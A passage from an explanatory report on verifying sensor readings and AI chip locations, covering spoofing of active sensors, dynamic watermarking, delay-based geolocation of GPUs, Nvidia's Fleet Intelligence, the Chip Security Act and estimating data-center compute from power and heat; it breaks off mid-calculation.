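where s is the emitted signal, g is the fraction of it that arrives, a is the attacker's signal and n is noise. When the emitter is off, s is zero, so a signal well above the noise must come from somewhere else. A lower alarm threshold detects weaker attacks but causes more false alarms.

PyCRA relies on the attacker's reaction time. An attacker who doesn't know when the emitter will switch off must detect the silence before they can stop transmitting, and the receiver can catch the false signal during that delay. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016), an extended version of the work, describes a "confusion phase" that makes the start of the silence harder to detect.

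*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that a fast enough attacker can get around this check. A digital receiver samples at intervals, so the attacker only needs to stop transmitting before the next sample. The original PyCRA paper used 200,000 samples a second, or one every 5 microseconds, and the attacking equipment in *Sampling Race* could react in 2.8 microseconds. If the emitter switches off just after one sample, the false signal stops 2.2 microseconds before the next, and the receiver detects nothing unusual.

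Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on the drop counter of a commercial infusion pump, using inexpensive electronics. A defender sampling more than about 357,000 times a second would have detected their attack, but an attacker with faster equipment could evade that too. They concluded that no effective general defense against spoofing active sensors existed at the time. They recommended adding different types of sensors, or enclosing the emitter, receiver and measured object to keep outside signals out. An enclosure is possible for a drop counter but not for a car's lidar.

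Switching off the emitter also interrupts the measurement. Doing it more often can reveal an attack sooner but leaves more gaps in the data, which is a problem for a machine that needs continuous readings. The method doesn't work for thermometers, microphones and other passive sensors, because they have no emitter to switch off.

### Random changes to a control signal

With a passive sensor, the defender can change the thing being measured. Dynamic watermarking adds small random changes to a machine's control signal and checks whether the sensor readings respond to them.

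The idea began as a defense against replayed readings. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop while the centrifuges spun too fast, so the operators saw nothing wrong. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the defense to any kind of false reading.

A refrigerated warehouse provides a simple example. If x is the difference between its temperature and the setting, then

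x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b[u(t) + e(t)] + w(t+1).

Here a is the fraction of the difference that remains after one step, u is the ordinary control signal, and w is a random disturbance such as a door opening, with variance σ². The secret signal e is +1 or −1, chosen at random at each step, and it changes the temperature by b degrees one way or the other. The controller receives the reported temperatures z and calculates

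r(t+1) = z(t+1) − a·z(t) − b·u(t),

which is the change that the ordinary control signal doesn't explain. If the readings are correct, r(t+1) equals b·e(t) + w(t+1), so over many steps

the average of e(t)·r(t+1) is close to b, and

the average of [r(t+1) − b·e(t)]² is close to σ².

The first average measures whether the readings respond to the secret signal. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests*, a 2019 paper, describes this as checking for correlation between measurements and the private excitation. Replayed or invented readings are unrelated to e, so the average is close to zero. The second average detects false values added to correct readings. If a is 0.9 and σ is 0.1°C, a constant false offset of 2°C adds 0.2°C to every r and raises this average from 0.01 to 0.05.

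Detection takes time because the disturbances have to average out. Suppose b is 0.2°C, the thermometer reports once a minute, and the alarm goes off if the first average falls below 0.1. The defender needs about 45 minutes of readings to detect a replay with high confidence. If b is only 0.02°C and the threshold is 0.01, the same test takes more than 15 hours. Smaller secret changes disturb the warehouse less but give the attacker much more time.

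An attacker can also mix true and false data. Wu, Pereira and colleagues (2017), in *New Directions*, describe a simulation in which wireless relays had to pass on messages containing secret test symbols. The relayed symbols matched the originals almost perfectly when the relay was cooperative, no better than chance when it sent random symbols, and somewhere in between when it corrupted only some of them. It took 50 to 100 symbols to decide whether a relay was cooperative. This took less than half a second because the symbols arrived much faster than temperature readings do.

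Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under certain conditions, attackers can avoid detection in the long run only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero, even if every sensor is false and the attackers cooperate. A majority vote can't guarantee this, because it fails once half of the sensors are false. But a large, brief false reading can still go undetected, because its effect on a long-run average disappears.

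The guarantee also requires a secure communication network, actuators that carry out commands as given, and an accurate model of the machine. The model matters because a constant offset of c adds c(1 − a) to r. For a quantity that doesn't return to a set value by itself, such as a ship's position, a can equal 1. The offset then affects r only at the moment it begins, so the test can miss it.

### Patterns in light and electricity

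Cornell researchers have used a similar method to protect video. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, vary the brightness of the lights at an event in a secret pattern so subtle that it looks like ordinary noise. Any camera that films the event also records the pattern. If c(t) is the pattern, the brightness of one point in the video is

y(t) = v(t) + r·c(t),

where r is the strength of the coded light from that point and v is everything else. Someone who knows the pattern can multiply the brightness in each frame by c(t) and average the results. The unrelated part v mostly cancels out, leaving a value proportional to r. Repeating this for every point produces a rough picture of the scene as the coded lights alone would have lit it.

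An object added to the video later doesn't contain the pattern, so it generally appears black in the recovered picture. Cuts show up as gaps in the pattern. A completely AI-generated video produces only random variations. Even a forger who knows about the method has to make both the visible video and the hidden picture plausible, which Michael and colleagues argue is harder than making an ordinary fake. They intend the method for interviews and public events, where the organizers control the lights but not the cameras.

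The coded lights can't show whether an event was staged, because actors would reflect the pattern too. So would a printed photograph. A fabricated scene on a bright screen should be easier to detect, since the screen produces its own light without the pattern. The organizers also have to keep the pattern secret, because anyone who knows it can add it to a fake.

The power grid can naturally leave a pattern in audio and video recordings. Mains electricity alternates about 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, but the exact frequency varies slightly as supply and demand change. These variations are nearly identical everywhere on the same grid. Wu and colleagues describe how investigators compare the pattern in a recording with records from the grid to check when it was made. This could expose an old recording played to a microphone today. However, the grid's frequency is not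 secret, so an attacker could remove the old pattern and add the current one.

A sensor's unintended responses can also help check its readings. *Side Auth* (Long and Fu, 2023) used the slight shaking of a phone's camera to check who was holding the phone. In a simulated silicone-mask attack on face recognition, this reduced false acceptances by up to 87.5 percent. The test involved only four people, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

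### Detection delay, false alarms and the sensor's owner

A defender can usually detect attacks sooner by accepting more false alarms. The outlier threshold of 3.841 rejects about one correct reading in 20, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Rejecting a correct reading does little harm in a Kalman filter, because another reading soon arrives. But an alarm that used the same threshold on one GPS reading a second would go off about three times a minute even without an attacker. Reducing false alarms to one a month would require a threshold of about 26, which would let through errors 2.6 times as large.

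| Defense | How soon it detects an attack | Likely cause of a false alarm | If the sensor's owner is the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding and filtering | Blocks attacks without detecting them | None | The owner may be able to remove them |
| Randomized sampling | After enough samples to measure the scatter | Real vibration | Works only if the owner can't learn the timing |
| Redundant sensors | At the next comparison | Poor calibration or real local differences | Works if enough sensors are out of the owner's reach |
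| Fusion with an outlier test | At the next reading for a large jump, possibly never for a slow drift | Unusually noisy readings | Fails if the owner can control the dominant sensor |
| Switching off the emitter | The next time the emitter is off | Background signals | Fails if the owner uses fast enough electronics |
| Dynamic watermarking | After many readings | An inaccurate model of the machine | Works only if the owner doesn't know the secret signal |
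| Noise-coded illumination | When someone checks the recording | Too little coded light in the scene | Works if someone else controls the lights |

None of these defenses reliably detects staged surroundings. A distant sensor can help, as it does for nuclear tests.

Dynamic watermarking is less reliable when the sensor's owner is the adversary. A company that runs both a warehouse's thermometer and its cooling system knows the secret signal and can calculate false readings that respond to it correctly. An insurer checking the company would have to control part of the cooling and keep the random changes secret. Even then, the company could put the thermometer in a small box cooled by the same system, so that the readings responded to the secret signal while the rest of the warehouse got warm. The insurer could detect this from the model only if the box reacted differently enough from the warehouse.

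The owner would also have to accept that the random changes worsen the system's performance. Satchidanandan and Kumar cite an earlier proposal to reduce this loss by switching between a controller optimized for performance and one that adds the secret signal. The proposal treats the choice of when to switch as a game against the attacker.

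## Proving where an AI chip is

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to keep them out of China, but buyers in other countries can resell or move the chips after delivery. Anyone checking a chip's location therefore has to assume its owner may be trying to deceive them. The leading proposal for checking from a distance is to time the chip's replies to messages, because no owner can make a signal travel faster than light.

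### Why governments want location evidence

Most of the restricted chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which AI companies use to train and run their models. Some buyers order directly from Nvidia or from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and many buy from small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders generally aren't liable if chips end up in China after a resale, unless they knew of the plan. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but tracing their sales may require help from a foreign government.

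The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, and smugglers can forge shipping documents. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to US senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

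Location evidence has other uses. Governments may one day sign agreements that limit AI development, and would need to know where the chips are to monitor compliance. Companies that rent GPUs may also want to check that the machines are in the country named in their contract.

A signed GPS position would be weak evidence of where a chip is. Satellite signals often don't reach indoors, so the receiver would need an outdoor antenna. The chip's owner would control that antenna and its cable, and could send false signals down the cable or relay genuine ones from a permitted country. The chip would then sign the wrong position.

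### How a reply time limits distance

Delay-based location verification uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. If ρ is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

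r = ½ρv.

The half is there because the signal has to go both ways. In optical fiber, v is about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometers per second. The fastest reply that Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used to locate one rented GPU took 0.79 milliseconds, so

r = ½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s = 79 km.

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore corresponds to 100 kilometers.

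The owner can make a reply slower by holding it back or sending it along a longer route, but can't make it faster than the signal can travel. Suppose a company has permission to run chips in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A chip that answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away and can't be in Hainan. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a slow connection.

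With several landmark servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. One nearby server can narrow the location more than dozens of distant ones. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling, along with a registry of where each chip is supposed to be.

Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, faster than signals in fiber, so an owner with a chain of radio links could reply within 0.79 milliseconds from up to 118 kilometers away. A verifier who wants a limit that holds for any equipment has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes each radius 50 percent larger. In the Singapore example, the 5-millisecond reply would still rule out Hainan.

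Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could also make a chip seem closer than it is by using unused fiber or other fast connections. Software that estimates distance from typical internet delays can then underestimate it, because ordinary traffic takes detours and waits in queues. A maximum distance calculated from the speed of light would still be correct.

The time a chip needs to compute its reply also affects the distance estimate. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the server counts this as travel time, the radius grows by 500 kilometers. If the server subtracts the expected 5 milliseconds, an owner who finds a way to sign in 2 milliseconds can move the chip 300 kilometers farther away unnoticed.

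Stefan Brands and David Chaum described a way around this in 1993, called distance bounding. The device first commits to a list of secret bits. The verifier then sends one random bit at a time, and the device immediately combines it with the next secret bit and returns the result. The verifier times only these replies. Afterward the device signs a record of the exchange, which can be slow because it isn't timed. A cheater who replies before the challenge arrives has to guess each answer, and the chance of guessing 32 in a row correctly is about one in 4 billion.

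A rudimentary version of delay-based verification already exists for Nvidia's H100 chip. Avellar and Grunewald cite cost estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not two nearby data centers on opposite sides of a border.

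The method works only when a chip is installed, switched on and connected to a network. It can't track a chip through shipping and storage, when a smuggler might divert it. An owner can also disconnect a chip at any time, and a chip that stops responding may be broken, in a warehouse or in another country. The verifier needs a rule for unresponsive chips, such as sending an inspector if a registered chip misses several checks.

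### What the signature must cover

The round-trip time sets an upper limit on the distance to whatever device replied. To locate a particular chip, the verifier also needs proof that this chip produced the reply.

The signature must cover the new challenge, or the owner could store old replies on a computer near the landmark server. It must identify the chip, so that one chip can't answer for another. It should also name the landmark server, so that nobody can present a reply to one server as a reply to another, and identify the firmware, since altered firmware might sign anything. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the company's attestation reports already cover part of this, with the results of checks on the GPU's software and a one-time number like the challenge. But that number shows only that a report is new, so the verifier still has to time the reply.

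The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If an owner copies the key into a decoy computer near the landmark server, the decoy will answer correctly and on time wherever the chip is. Without the key, the decoy would have to forward each challenge to the distant chip and wait for the answer, and the server would detect the extra delay.

Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia didn't design the system that protects these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They suggest that such a person might extract the keys with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. A smuggler would have to repeat the work for each chip, because each has its own key. That makes extraction less attractive to a small reseller than to a government that wants thousands of chips and already has a suitable laboratory.

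### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a stored number. These differences give two GPUs of the same model slightly different internal timing. Their program makes a GPU's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter, and each block records the values it receives. The recorded values show the order in which the blocks reached the counter, and the list of them is the chip's fingerprint.

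A starting number, called a seed, determines which threads in each block take part and how long they wait. Different seeds give different fingerprints. Before a chip is sold, the verifier runs the program with many seeds and stores the results. After the sale, the verifier sends a seed that it has never used with that chip before, so the owner can't answer with an old fingerprint. To compare a new fingerprint x with a stored fingerprint y, the verifier adds up the differences between their values:

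D = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + …

The stored fingerprint with the smallest D identifies the chip.

Tee and Happel tested this fingerprinting on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent. The result is encouraging because all 24 chips were the same model, but the test was small. If the 98.8 percent rate held for 100,000 GPUs, each round of single checks would misidentify about 1,200 of them. The real number would probably be higher, because more chips mean more close matches. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip at larger scale. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and temperature changes.

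Speed is a bigger problem for proving location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the owner could make the program 1 percent faster, for example by overclocking the GPU, the 29 milliseconds saved would allow the chip to be 2,900 kilometers farther away. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem, but they haven't ruled out that someone could speed up their program or simulate its result. For now the fingerprint can help show which chip answered, but not where it is.

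Alpay and Alpay developed a different fingerprint for customers who rent a GPU and want to check the provider's claims without relying on Nvidia's keys. Their program measures how long each processing block takes to read from different parts of memory. On a GPU running at full load for six hours, the measurements typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles.

The program can also reveal what type of GPU is running. Nvidia's B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, and reading memory across the join takes about 30 extra cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds. An older V100 shows no such division, so a provider couldn't easily pass it off as a B200.

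The evidence on individual chips is weaker. The fingerprints distinguished two GPUs perfectly, but these were different products, with 170 and 188 processing blocks. Alpay and Alpay did not test two chips of the same model and relied on earlier research to claim that the method could tell them apart. This matters for export controls because an owner with a thousand identical chips might leave one behind and use it to respond to checks on all the others.

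### The 44-kilometer result

Alpay and Alpay also tried to locate their rented GPUs. For the B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide internet measurement network, to time replies from the machine. One probe reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, so they assumed the position was wrong and discarded the probe. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of the data center the provider claimed, and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. For a V100 farther from the nearest reliable probe, the figure was 270 kilometers.

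A looser test shows how much the result depends on nearby landmarks. For a machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. The test ruled out nine cities, including Sydney, Tokyo and New York, but accepted Reykjavik as well as Sofia, although the two are about 3,700 kilometers apart. (The paper counts 11 decoys in this test but lists only ten.) Alpay and Alpay excluded Reykjavik because a Bulgarian telecom company operated the machine's internet connection, which is useful information but doesn't physically limit where the machine could be.

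The 44-kilometer result is better evidence of where the server's internet connection is than of where the GPU is. The probes timed replies from a network port on the host machine, and the GPU did not compute those replies. Alpay and Alpay put the timing data and the GPU's fingerprint into one certificate so that nobody can change either unnoticed. But a dishonest provider could run a machine in the claimed data center that answers the probes and forwards the customer's work to a GPU in another country. The certificate would then combine the machine's correct location with the distant GPU's correct fingerprint.

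Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this kind of deception because a stand-in can't reproduce it. That would be true if the probes had timed a reply containing the fingerprint, but they didn't. If they had, the time needed to compute the fingerprint would have made the circles much larger.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that customers can install to monitor the temperature, power use and errors of their GPUs. The announcement did not mention finding smuggled chips, but Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the software could also estimate a GPU's location from the communication delay between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide describes the accuracy as similar to that of IP geolocation, which infers a computer's location from its internet address. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could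 indicate which country chips were in but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

The product, Fleet Intelligence, was generally available by May 2026. Nvidia says a program on the server collects data from the GPUs and sends it to the company's cloud service. Supported GPUs also sign measurements of their own firmware and configuration, which Nvidia compares with the expected values every day or on request. Only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support this check, called attestation. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports only the monitoring.

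The signed check can show that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not where the GPU is. Nvidia doesn't explain in either of its two descriptions how it measures delay or whether the GPU itself signs the timed replies. If the GPU doesn't sign them, the software has the same weakness as Alpay and Alpay's certificate, because a customer could put the computer that communicates with Nvidia in one country and the GPUs in another.

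On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the system as using server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

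### Dummy servers and site visits

A data center's owner can stage what inspectors see if they visit in person instead of checking remotely. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, the indictment alleges that the conspirators replaced servers they had already shipped to China with non-working replicas that had manufacturer's labels and serial number stickers. One defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

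If the allegations are true, this was a case of staged surroundings. The inspectors would have seen real boxes with the expected labels, and a signed photograph of the racks would have been just as misleading. A remote check would have caught the replicas easily, because a server that doesn't work can't sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers only for a first screening and then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and checking its signature.

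Inspectors can't test every chip in a large data center, so they have to take a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips are dummies and the inspectors test n of them, the chance that they find no dummies is about

(1 − f)ⁿ.

Testing 30 chips has a 4 percent chance of missing the fraud if one chip in ten is a dummy, and a 74 percent chance if one in a hundred is. In the second case, inspectors need to test about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding a dummy. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, since an owner would steer them toward the genuine chips.

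Visits can also catch decoys that remote checks miss. A decoy with stolen keys would pass a landmark server's check, but an inspector might notice that the building contains one small computer instead of a thousand GPUs.

Avellar and Grunewald consider two other methods. An inspector can direct a live video tour, asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. This is cheaper than a visit, but the company controls the scene and might substitute AI-generated video. The government can also pick a chip at random and require its owner to send it to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 percent a year in a study of 1,056 GPUs), so a few extra removals would add little work. However, someone could fly a chip from China to Singapore in less than a day and still meet the deadline.

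| Method | What it can show | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | A device with the chip's key is within a certain distance | Copy the key into a decoy near the landmark server |
| Visit | The equipment is there on the day | Set up dummies or bring chips in for the visit |
| Live video tour | The camera is showing the expected equipment | Stage the scene or generate the video |
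| Random return request | The owner can produce a particular chip by the deadline | Bring the chip back from another country in time |

Avellar and Grunewald rate the delay-based check, visits and return requests as highly effective and video as moderately effective. These ratings are their judgment, and nobody has tested the methods against each other. They recommend running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This makes good use of a small enforcement budget. To pass both checks, a smuggler would need a decoy that answers challenges and a convincing room full of equipment.

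### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect.

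The committee's text of the Act is broader than the location-tracking requirement that news reports often describe. A mechanism can be part of the chip's hardware, firmware or software, or it can be a physical measure. The Commerce Department would choose among options that include timed replies and periodic on-site audits or inventories, so it could comply with the law without requiring any chip to answer a landmark server.

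Rehman, who has no legal background, objects to the word "periodic" because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The alleged fraud with dummy servers supports this objection, since fake equipment takes time to set up. The text neither forbids nor requires surprise inspections.

The Act was not yet law at the start of December 2026. In July lawmakers had moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Faisal reports that congressional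 leaders then agreed to include the three measures, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

### The case for the Act and the industry's objections

Supporters of location checks argue that the government can't enforce export controls if it loses track of chips at the border. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Avellar and Grunewald add that a check is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive or more likely to fail, even if it can be evaded.

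The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

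Both sides have a point, because feasibility depends on whom the check has to stop. Existing technology can show that a working chip with an honest owner is in roughly the right place. Alpay and Alpay obtained a useful limit for the host machine with public equipment, and Nvidia is already requiring some customers to use its own tool. But "untested" is accurate for an owner who has physical access to the chips, the skill to extract keys and control of the local network, because nobody has published a test of a complete system against such an owner.

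Customers may also fear that a chip that responds to an American company's servers could leak information or shut down on command. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software, it said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It also made the program on the customer's server read-only and published its source code for inspection. A location check needs only a signed reply from the chip, not the ability to disable it. However, the landmark servers add a new target, because someone who took control of one could falsify its timing measurements.

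The direct cost appears small. The highest estimate for running landmark servers comes to $125 per GPU per year when spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers. Delays to legitimate business may cost more. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US company that sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that new US export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He said his company would gladly use Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

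A reliable location check would still leave one way around the export controls. Chinese companies can rent time on GPUs in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet, without the chips leaving the data center where they are allowed to be. The US government introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026. Enforcing them requires evidence of who is using the chips and for what, which a reply time can't provide.

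## Measuring what a data center is doing

A reply time can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether it is training a new AI model, running a finished one or simulating the weather. Agreements on AI may depend on that difference. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a treaty could set a similar limit. Researchers who design checks for such limits call the company or country being inspected the prover and whoever inspects it the verifier.

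A chip can't compute without drawing current and giving off heat, so physical measurements could help the verifier. But the prover owns the building, the wiring and the cooling around every sensor.

### Chip-hours, power, heat and network traffic

The simplest measure of activity is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. Cloud companies already charge by it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they also record power draw and network traffic for commercial reasons. Chip-hours give an upper limit on the work done, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. But they are a poor guide to the actual amount, because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND.

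Power readings show how much energy the chips used and how their demand rose and fell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The warning is fair for slow readings of total power, but fast recordings of a single chip's current have been better at telling workloads apart.

Temperature provides a check on the power meter, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If water carries the heat away, the power is

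P = mCΔT,

where m is the mass of water that flows past each second, C is the energy that warms a kilogram of water by 1°C (about 4,190 joules), and ΔT is the rise in the water's temperature. A thousand chips at 700 watts each would warm a flow of 16.7 kilograms a second by 10°C. A hundred secret chips on the same cooling loop would raise this to 11°C, so the verifier would need thermometers and flow meters accurate to a few percent.

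Network traffic can help identify training. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates to its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. At 0.1 gigabytes a second, it would take more than half an hour to send a full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter. The limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange less data.

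A verifier can take power readings from sensors inside the chips or from external meters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that the operator controls the software that reads the built-in sensors. A dishonest operator could invent the readings or replay those of a permitted job. Nvidia's GPUs can already sign reports on their firmware, but this does not make power or activity readings trustworthy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that the tamper-resistant circuits and attested monitoring firmware needed for trustworthy readings do not yet exist.

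An external probe around a power cable senses the magnetic field of the current, so its reading never passes through the prover's chips or software. The verifier can inspect the probe beforehand and give it a signing key. A valid signature would then show which probe produced a reading, but not that the probe was on the right cable.

### Errors in honest readings

Built-in power readings can be wrong even if nobody tampers with them. Most recent Nvidia GPUs pass their supply current through small resistors and measure the voltage across them. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with a program that switched between high and low power at regular intervals. They also connected an external meter to the GPUs they could physically reach.

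The A100's built-in power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only 25 of them. Suppose a chip repeatedly draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and 100 watts for the next 75. Its average power is 175 watts, but the reading could be 400 or 100, depending on which part of the cycle the sensor measures. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the reported power of the same program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. When the program's cycle differed slightly from 100 milliseconds, the readings drifted up and down even though the program kept repeating the same work. This is aliasing, which can also make a fast tone look like slow motion in an accelerometer's output.

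The H100's "instant" power reading covers a 25-millisecond window, while its default reading is an average over the past second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, the GPU's window was only 20 milliseconds, and its "instant" reading also included the ordinary processor's power.

Nvidia's documentation listed an accuracy of 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of around 5 percent, or 35 watts for a 700-watt chip. Timing errors were much larger. When the team ran nine ordinary programs once each and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were off by an average of 39 percent. Repeating each program many times, shifting its timing and correcting for the sensor's delay reduced the average error to about 5 percent. Researchers can do that in a laboratory, but an inspector can't ask a working data center to repeat all its jobs.

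Some of these problems have become easier to avoid. A 2023 driver update added an instantaneous reading on more GPUs, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that new values still arrive only about ten times a second. Many researchers now use a GPU counter that adds up energy use, like a household electricity meter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) subtracts the counter's value at the start of a job from its value at the end, because the one-second averages blur short events. AMD's MI250X also reports a running average that smooths out short peaks, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026).

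The accuracy of Nvidia's energy counter is still uncertain. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives an error of 5 percent for Nvidia's power readings, citing the company's documentation. But Kimpson and colleagues traced the documented figure to GPU generations more than a decade old, and found no published accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter.

External meters can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) measured a server with four H100s using a calibrated meter with an error of 0.07 percent plus 0.04 percent of its measuring range. However, a meter outside a server measures the combined power of everything in it. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), which studies servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, subtracts the power of the GPUs, processors and memory from the total. The remainder still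 combines fans, conversion losses, storage and other parts.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the verifier compares the total work the chips did with the work the prover declared. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the total, too little capacity is left for a large secret training run. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the comparison.

**Assume efficient software.** The verifier counts the hours during which chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared work needed:

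H = D/(Rμ).

Here D is the number of operations the declared work requires, R is the chip's peak number of operations per hour, and μ is the share of that peak that efficient software can reach. Suppose 1,000 chips run for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours. Each chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the prover declares 3.46 × 10²² operations. If efficient software reaches 50 percent of the peak, the declared work accounts for only about 19,200 chip-hours.

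The missing 4,800 chip-hours could be secret work, or the prover's software might reach only 40 percent of the peak. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help honest provers make their software more efficient. Assuming a lower efficiency would also avoid the false alarm, but it would let a prover with better software hide work.

**Estimate operations from energy.** If P is the chips' power and η is the number of operations they perform per joule, the total number of operations is

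N = ∫P(t)η(t) dt.

(Baker and colleagues write the efficiency as operations per watt. A watt is already a joule per second, so the units work only with operations per joule.)

A thousand chips at 700 watts each use

1,000 × 700 W × 86,400 s ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁰ joules

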